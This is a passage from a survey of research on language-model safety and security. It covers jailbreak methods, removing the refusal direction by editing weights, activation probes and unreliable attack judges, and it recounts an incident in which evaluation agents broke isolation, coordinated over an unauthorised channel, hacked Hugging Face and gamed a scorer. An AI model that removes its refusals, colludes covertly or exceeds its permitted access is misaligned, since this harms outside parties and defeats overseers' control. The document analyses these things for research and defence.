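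As a sign of unfinished learning, they counted the tokens that a model without safety training still rates as more likely than the trained model does. Harmful contexts had more of these than harmless ones, 45 against 30 at the first positions and 35 against 25 after the fifteenth. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words. Penalising such tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing cut the success of four-token forced openings from 47.5% to 0.2%. Bach and colleagues then built the penalty into a further round of training, and tested four models against longer forced openings:

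| Model | Success of forced openings before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The gains are large but uneven, and on Llama-2 the simpler method of Qi and colleagues did almost as well, at 0.8%. The results are stronger evidence that the remedy works than that the explanation is right, because any penalty that keeps the model away from its untrained version throughout an answer might help. The token counts compare the untrained Llama 3.1 with the trained Llama 3, so part of the difference may come from the change of release.

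*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise explanation. Suppose the model gives the next token of a refusal probability $p$. Training minimises $-\ln p$, and the slope of this loss with respect to the model's score for that token is $-(1-p)$. The correction therefore has size 0.9 at $p = 0.1$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can continue it, so training has little left to correct.

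Lyu and colleagues proved that if the untrained model gives every token after some position a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the training signal at those positions shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the training steps are small enough, the later parts of the answer then hardly change. But in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first positions and levelled off at around 0.5. This leaves a correction of about half the maximum size, so the effect in real models is probably weaker than in the theorem. Lyu and colleagues describe the measurements as evidence for a softer version of their assumption.

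A model's tendency to continue what it has begun should also operate in the middle of an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested attacks that insert a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, and over 75% succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. Protecting only the opening of an answer is therefore not enough.

Their defence is a form of adversarial training. For each harmful request, it tests 32 positions in a refusal, picks the one from which the model is most likely to continue the harmful passage, and trains the model to refuse from there. The table gives success rates against Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

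| Further training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 positions | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

As with the Go programs, each defence worked best against the attack used to train it. On Gemma-2-9b-it, the third method was worse than the second against harmful openings. But it helped against some attacks not used in its training, and cut GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%. The order of training may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as much as standard training did.

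All of these measurements come from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with public weights. Outsiders can't examine the largest commercial models in the same way, so they don't know how deep those models' refusals go.

### One direction for refusal

The experiments so far describe refusal by the words that come out. Researchers have also looked for it in the activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and ran each on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then subtracted one average from the other:

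$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\ \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\ \text{harmless}} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations at a chosen layer and at one of the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. In a toy layer with two activations, if harmful instructions average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), then $r$ is (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first activation. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate for $r$, and the researchers kept the one that affected refusal most with the least other damage.

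The direction, a difference between two averages, might be only a by-product of refusal, so further experiments changed the models' activations along it. Removing the component along this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

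Researchers can make the removal permanent by editing the weights, and the edited models keep their other abilities largely intact. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78.0% and 84.3% of requests. The edited Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to between 61.0% and 79.9% without their standard system prompt, which contains safety instructions, but to only 4.4% to 22.6% with it. Something other than this direction must therefore help the Llama-2 models refuse when the system prompt is present.

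For security, the result means that safety training gives little protection once an attacker has the weights. The same experiment is somewhat encouraging for safety researchers, because it showed that a behaviour could be found and controlled inside 13 different networks.

### Evidence for more than one direction

The method of averages produces only one direction for each layer and position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by gradient descent. Their loss is lower when removing a direction leads to harmful answers, adding it leads to refusals, and removing it leaves harmless answers unchanged. The directions they found had fewer side effects. Removing the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new one lowered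 it only to 56.7.

They then searched for whole sets of directions of the form

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

where the $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With two of them, the set is a wedge that contains every mixture of $b_1$ and $b_2$. Every direction in such a cone should control refusal, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

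Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that do not affect each other when one is removed, and found several. A defence that monitors only one direction could miss an attack that acts through another.

Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of refusal.

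The two findings are compatible if, for example, each direction of length 1 is an equal mixture of a shared part and its own part, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a similarity of 0.5, and adding either one strengthens the shared part equally. Removing the first direction from the second leaves all of the second's own part and half of the shared part. In the experiments, removing the safety direction also left some refusals in place. The researchers chose test requests so that the unmodified models refused half of those they should refuse. After the removal, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Results from sparse autoencoders also suggested a common core of features, with smaller groups for particular categories.

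Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the template tokens after it cluster by whether the model refuses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 96.0% of harmful instructions with the template tokens and 58.9% without them. In a task designed to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, steering along them had opposite effects. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

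Playing a character can suppress refusal by another route. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examined a direction for a compliant persona, which lowers refusal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, whereas a direction that simply cancelled the refusal direction would have a similarity of −1.

### Why one attack works on several models

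An attacker who can't see a model's weights may develop an attack on an open model and then use it on the hidden one. HarmBench includes a version of GCG that optimises strings on several models at once so that they work on others. In the comparison by Arditi and colleagues, this version succeeded in 36.6% to 48.4% of cases against Qwen models that complied with at most 9.5% of direct requests. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, it succeeded in 15.2% of cases, compared with 0% for direct requests.

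Part of the explanation is probably that developers train their models in similar ways. GCG usually searches for a string that makes a compliant opening likely, and Qi and colleagues argue that it works by exploiting shallow refusals. If safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response in most chat models, a string that gets past it in one model targets the same weakness in the others.

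Jailbreaks in ordinary language depend even less on one model's weights. Wei and colleagues note that people can usually understand them and often reuse them for many requests. Any model that follows instructions has to weigh those instructions against its safety training, which would explain why attacks based on the same two principles worked on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Adversarial strings may also transfer between models because the models share features, as in the image experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues. Language models from different companies learn from similar text, and Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in every model they tried. They also found that adversarial strings interfere with how this direction passes through the network. But they computed each model's direction separately, so this doesn't show that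 the directions in two models correspond, or that one string disrupts both in the same way.

### Defences that act on activations

Several defences leave the wording of the prompt aside and work on the activations. Latent adversarial training changes the activations during training in whatever way does the most damage, and trains the model to behave well anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, h(x)+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

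This is the objective of ordinary adversarial training, with the change $\delta$ applied to the activations $h(x)$ instead of the input. Researchers hope that many different prompts cause similar changes inside the network, so that training against those changes also protects against prompts nobody thought of. Lyu and colleagues describe one version that steers the activations towards a particular bad behaviour. Another version alters the numbers that encode each token, and the resulting robustness carried over to GCG and other attacks that use real text.

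Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, are meant to disrupt the harmful answer itself. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from those of the original model until they have little in common. A second loss keeps the activations on harmless text as they were. A jailbreak may still get the model to start a harmful answer, but the model should then be unable to continue it sensibly.

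*RefusalGuard* (2026) is a method for protecting refusals during later fine-tuning. It records the cone of refusal directions in the original model and tracks how the activations for harmful inputs move relative to that cone.

Probes read a model's activations without changing the model. A probe typically computes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the text if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers were much easier to tell apart at these tokens than at the answer's own words, and the separation grew as the answer went on. A probe can therefore detect a harmful answer long after the model has failed to refuse at the start.

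Several defences of this general kind have weakened considerably under adaptive attacks.

Even without an attacker, a probe may do badly on new kinds of data. Suppose one kind of harmful request shifts the activations by 4 units along the probe's direction, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A threshold at 2 misses about 2% of these requests. If another kind shifts the activations equally far, but in a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the first, the shift along the probe's direction is only 2 and the probe misses half. At the similarities that Joad and colleagues typically measured, it would miss between a third and two thirds.

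That calculation assumes a probe trained on one category. The directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest, so a probe should carry over better among them. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories, and removing it suppressed refusals broadly. That suggests training probes on varied data, as in the coin game, where a little variety helped a great deal. But Li and colleagues found that the direction for bad medical advice was unrelated to the one for insecure code, so even a probe trained on varied data might miss a category it wasn't trained on.

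### Who decides that an attack worked?

Nearly all the success rates above depend on an automated judge, usually another language model. The judge has to generalise too, because jailbroken models often produce text unlike the examples the judge was tested on.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels. The labelled answers came from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. On average, the judges performed only slightly better than chance. Some attacks appeared stronger than they were because they exploited the judges' mistakes.

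Repeated sampling is the clearest case of judge errors inflating an attack's success rate. One attack generates up to 10,000 answers to the same request and keeps the one that a judge rates as most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about ten of the 10,000, and the attack will count as a success even if the model never complied. Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. With a precision of 0.5, a reported rate of 60% becomes 30%.

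Their result applies to difficult cases, because they labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The sample also cannot show how much harm that first judge missed. They counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. This is the standard security researchers use for a broken refusal.

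Judges also miss harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that a purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall (the share of harmful answers it catches) of 0.974. Three general language models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 200 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the measured success rate would be about 23% with the classifier. With general models that have a precision of 0.9, it would be about 14% at the highest of these recalls and about 1% at the lowest.

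Harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the general models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single refusal sentence at the start did so in 39% to 88%. This could affect results on deeper refusals, because a model trained to break off and refuse may produce answers that mix harmful text with apologies. If the judge treats these answers more leniently than the old ones, part of the measured improvement comes from that leniency. It probably can't explain all of the drop from 57.0% to 4.5%, but it could explain small differences between two defences. Gao recommends that researchers publish their judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample and attack the judge as well as the model.

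## What deployed systems and incident reports show

Most people use large models through a company's interface, with filters and extra instructions around them. Evidence about these systems comes from organised attacks on live models and from incident reports, many written by the companies themselves.

### A contest to break agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest on the Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where people compete for money to make AI systems misbehave. Contestants attacked 22 agents, each a language model with tools and rules to follow, in 44 realistic settings. In one successful attack, a user talked a medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records.

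The contestants sent 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in 30, got an agent to break a rule. That rate is low for a single try, but an attacker can keep trying. If each try had an independent 1 in 30 chance of success, ten tries would produce at least one success 29% of the time, and a hundred tries 97%. That fits the results, in which nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries. The calculation is crude because contestants learned from their failures and could reuse attacks that had worked.

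The organisers ran some of the most effective attacks on 19 models to test whether they transferred. They transferred well, both between models and between tasks. Every attack in this set had already worked somewhere, so the set's success rate is a poor guide to how well a typical attack works, but a real attacker would also choose attacks that had already worked. Larger and more capable models were not much more robust, as Wei and colleagues had predicted in 2023.

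The contest can't show whether similar safety training, shared features or the tendency to follow instructions caused the transfer. Telling these apart would require access to the models' activations, which companies rarely give outsiders.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a smaller contest in which layered defences made attacks harder. Of 504 people who registered, 217 took part, and they had ten days for 11 challenges. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several defences. Even so, a single successful attacker is enough to breach a system. Getting a model to produce forbidden output was easier (a success rate of about 82.5%) than extracting protected data (about 74.6%).

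The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. This increase of about 40-fold is based on only two models and one subject area, which developers guard especially closely.

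### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic without anyone attacking it. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the sycophantic update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

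An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can end up rewarding flattery over honesty. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.2 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, 1.10 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering answer leads by 1.5 to 1.2. A developer who raised the weight on the ratings gradually would see no problem until it passed about 0.57.

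OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

The trial had a control group, which evidence from incidents usually lacks, because it compared users of the new version with users of the old one. But it was a poor way to catch flattery because it measured whether users liked the answers, which is close to what the new training signal rewarded. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would call avoiding sycophancy a requirement that the developers left out of their sample. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, and only OpenAI could test it properly, by training the same update again without the ratings.

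### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of its models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

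The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, accounted for a smaller part.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

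According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks given to the agents. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the channel. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is among the better evidence on causes, because the agents were otherwise in much the same situation.

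### What the agents were after

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it for full marks. But in their written reasoning, the agents drew on a published paper about ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also read their records and disqualify a flag obtained by a shortcut. Hundreds of agents then worked for days on ways to fool a check that OpenAI had never switched on. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

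Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack at its busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
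| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents mainly sought information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly sought solutions or records. OpenAI instead describes agents that looked for the solutions online. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators also thought the attack was aimed at benchmark materials such as reference solutions. The accounts overlap, since 89 of the 100 agents mentioned solutions or records. But the difference matters for prevention, because keeping the answers secret would do little to stop agents that were trying to learn how they would be judged.

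The labels may also be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, produced them. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them in detail and could not rule out that the model had misled them. A model's written reasoning also may not match the computation that produced its actions.

The investigators read a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. This contradicts an early report by Fortune (2026) that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. Of 533 agents that were already using the channel when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered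 alerting a human, and none that did.

### Failed isolation or learned cheating

A security researcher would call this a containment failure. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, when agents were already misusing an internal service, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found evidence of a serious compromise. OpenAI took countermeasures and restarted the tests on 7 July, but did not detect the new activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's report as a story of missed warnings.

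On this reading, the agents' motives matter little. A company that tests hacking tools should assume that anything inside the test may try to break out, and should build several independent barriers so that one flaw is not enough to let it escape. In effect, hundreds of agents carried out an adaptive attack on OpenAI's own controls, sharing their discoveries with each other. OpenAI draws much the same lesson, and expects criminals to use groups of agents in this way.

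For an alignment researcher, the more worrying question is why the agents tried. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the main model. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to access the original, copied it, and received full reward. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as one of the runs progressed, and training sometimes rewarded those attempts too.

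OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the agents' cooperation. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this behaviour generalised to improvised channels. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during training, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says it first treated the incident mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that it happened because models resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

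This looks like reward hacking that spread from training to a new setting, as it did in Anthropic's experiments with coding tasks. But a simple drive for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some damaged their own chances in order to run experiments for the others. One gave up a large remaining budget, although its reasoning suggested that it already had almost no chance of a good score. Others left scripts to report on the scorer after they had finished, when the information could no longer help them.

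The scoring itself may have encouraged cheating. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors pointed out that an agent failed equally whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. Suppose success scores 1, honest failure scores 0, and getting caught costs $c$. If cheating works with probability $p$, it pays on average when

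$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, cheating has to work more than half the time to be worthwhile, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90% of the time. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one of the causes. But an evaluation does not train the model, so its scoring rules could have affected the agents only through habits from training or through what the agents expected the rules to be.

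In a less sinister version of the alignment reading, the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and communicating and hiding information helped it do so. A commenter suggested this in response to an essay that one of the investigators wrote for Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI's data give it some support, since agents allowed to reason more were more likely to use the channel.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

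The two readings partly explain different things, so both could be right. Failed isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, and learned cheating explains why they were looking for a way out. The readings differ on which repair matters more, and experiments could help settle that.

Researchers could rerun the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, with no access to real systems, and count the model's attempts to get out. They would compare versions of the model from different stages of training with a version trained without the faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. If the version trained without those tasks rarely tried to get out, the rewards would be the likely cause. OpenAI's finding that cheating rose during training is weaker evidence that rewards were the cause, because the model was also becoming more capable and could find more ways to cheat.

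In another experiment, researchers could tell the agents that any correct flag counts. Agents aiming only for a high score should then submit the flag and stop. If agents kept exploring, their behaviour would need another explanation, such as a habit of helping other agents.

OpenAI has run one comparison of this kind, which found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the software and instructions from its products. The result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Whether that is reassuring depends on the cause, because safety training in the laboratory has sometimes made a model behave well in familiar conversations while it continued to misbehave elsewhere.

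Outsiders can't run most of these experiments. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, which OpenAI has made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came almost entirely from those that had found the channel, so Wijk and colleagues could not compare agents that took part with those that never looked for it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, but they say the removals did not affect their conclusions.

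According to The Decoder, METR says future investigations should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

### Incidents that stay private

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Bonta's explanation concerns management and is compatible with either reading of the agents' behaviour.

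According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If the figures are right, about two thirds of the known cases were missing from the public record, and the published ones may not be typical, which would limit what others can learn from them. Companies may find it easiest to publish cases that an outside victim has already noticed. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to it.

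In a later case, the complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its isolation, an agent got out during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. If this is accurate, the stronger isolation had cut detection time from days to minutes but had not stopped agents from trying to get out.

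Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate without the number of runs in which no incident occurred. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation alone and withheld the exact number.

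## What publication records and researchers' own accounts show about the two communities

The break-in at Hugging Face can count as a security problem or a safety problem. The two fields are hard to compare because researchers disagree about which problems belong to each.

### Dividing the fields by intent

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They therefore separate the two by whether the harm is intended. Qi and colleagues instead distinguish the fields by what each protects. Safety work typically protects the world from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders.

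Intent is an awkward way to separate safety from security when someone exploits a flaw that nobody intended. By Lin and colleagues' definitions, the cow detector has a safety failure when snow hides the grass and a security failure when a thief hides it, although training on photos of cows on other ground might fix both. Intent therefore classifies the incidents but not the flaw. Lin and colleagues recognise that the fields overlap here, and describe attackers who exploit a model's predictable biases and repairs that accidentally open new weaknesses.

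The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues give hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders as examples of adversaries. OpenAI's agents were none of these, but they wrote that they knew their actions were unintended, and carried on. The incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its own system did harm the company had not intended, and a security failure for Hugging Face, because an outsider broke in. Qi and colleagues' criterion also gives both answers, depending on whose system one considers.

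Other researchers see the fields as connected but disagree about how. According to Qi and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues (2016) concentrated on accidents and treated security as a closely related field, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) counted many security problems as safety, and Thacker (2023) made security the larger field. As a result, academics might call for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover attacks, while policymakers who read the term narrowly leave attacks out.

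Funders have also separated the two fields. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for defences against such adversaries in a separate programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. The split between safety and security is older than AI. Governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and the two fields developed different laws and ways of sharing information.

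In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name is weak evidence about what researchers do, and counts of their papers are somewhat better evidence.

### Attack papers and defence papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, collected the works cited by 16 review articles on AI security and privacy. Zhang labelled them by hand as attacks, defences or neither, going by the title, the review's description and, where necessary, the abstract. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers:

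| Where the paper appeared | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |

All four leading security conferences published more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from about 2 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. The large AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI each published somewhat more defence papers. Computer-vision conferences, unlike the other AI venues, published more attack papers than defence papers, with a ratio of 4.6 to 1 at CVPR and higher ratios at two others.

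Zhang thinks that attacks are easier to publish. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model, whereas a defence has to withstand many attacks, including ones designed against it, without making the model much worse at its task. Companies also keep many of their defences private. Zhang doubts that the gap between attack and defence papers simply reflects a young field's need to find out first how its systems fail, because the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when the field was already growing quickly and researchers had mapped several kinds of attack.

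The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.4. One review, on attacks that work without access to a model's weights, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, and the ratio falls to 1.1 without it. Another, on defences with a mathematical guarantee, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences, and the ratio rises to 1.9 if only that review is removed.

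The difference between security and AI venues seems more reliable because it appears at all four security conferences. Part of it could still come from that one review of defences, if most of the works it cites appeared at AI conferences. The AI venues also represent safety researchers poorly, since anybody can publish an attack or a defence there. Zhang acknowledges that the sample may not fully cover safety and alignment.

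### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. The model labelled 2,182 of them as safety papers, and none of those abstracts named a Black community. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

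The topics changed as well. The numbers of papers in this table follow from the published shares:

| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents reason and choose) | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

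Safety researchers published about 22 times as many interpretability papers in 2025 as in 2020, but interpretability's share of their papers fell because work on attacks, defences and control grew much faster. Silva and Oduro warn that the 2020 shares are unstable, since a single paper accounts for almost three percentage points. They link the shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and to train.

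Only part of the 60% is security work. Every paper under "capability control" is about alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend and does not require an attacker. Three other topics are closer to security: red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults (422 papers over the six years), adversarial robustness (127) and safeguards (124). Together they make up 31% of the safety papers. By another count, 21.4% of safety papers design attacks, compared with 3.5% of ethics papers. So a substantial minority of safety researchers at these conferences do the kind of work that security researchers do.

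To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the classification on samples. The two models agreed in 98% of cases on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They agreed in 85% of cases on whether that concern was a main goal of the paper, but most papers meet that criterion, so the models would often have agreed by chance.

The sample leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and security conferences. Only 28 of the safety papers are about controlling untrusted models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This doesn't show that few people study these topics, because companies and institutes publish much of their work as reports. Such a count can miss work like the study of reward hacking on Anthropic's own coding tasks.

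### Are adversarial images a safety topic?

Silva and Oduro count work on adversarial robustness as safety when it concerns language models and agents, and as reliability when it concerns image classifiers. A paper on adversarial examples for the cow detector would therefore count as reliability.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) counted work on adversarial examples as safety research. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that groups scientific papers into clusters by their citations. They found eight clusters with a large share of safety work, containing 15,197 papers in total. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples. Their search terms probably contributed to this, because they included "adversarial example" but left out "distributional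 shift" as too common a phrase in machine learning.

Because the map clusters papers by citation, it also gives some indication of which papers build on one another. Adversarial examples had their own clusters, separate from those for interpretability and for reward learning, in which a model infers from people what it should aim for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that turned worries about accidents into technical problems, was in another cluster, along with books about superintelligence. This pattern could reflect separate communities or just separate topics, because papers usually cite work on their own subject. The clusters also predate August 2021, when few people outside research had used a language model.

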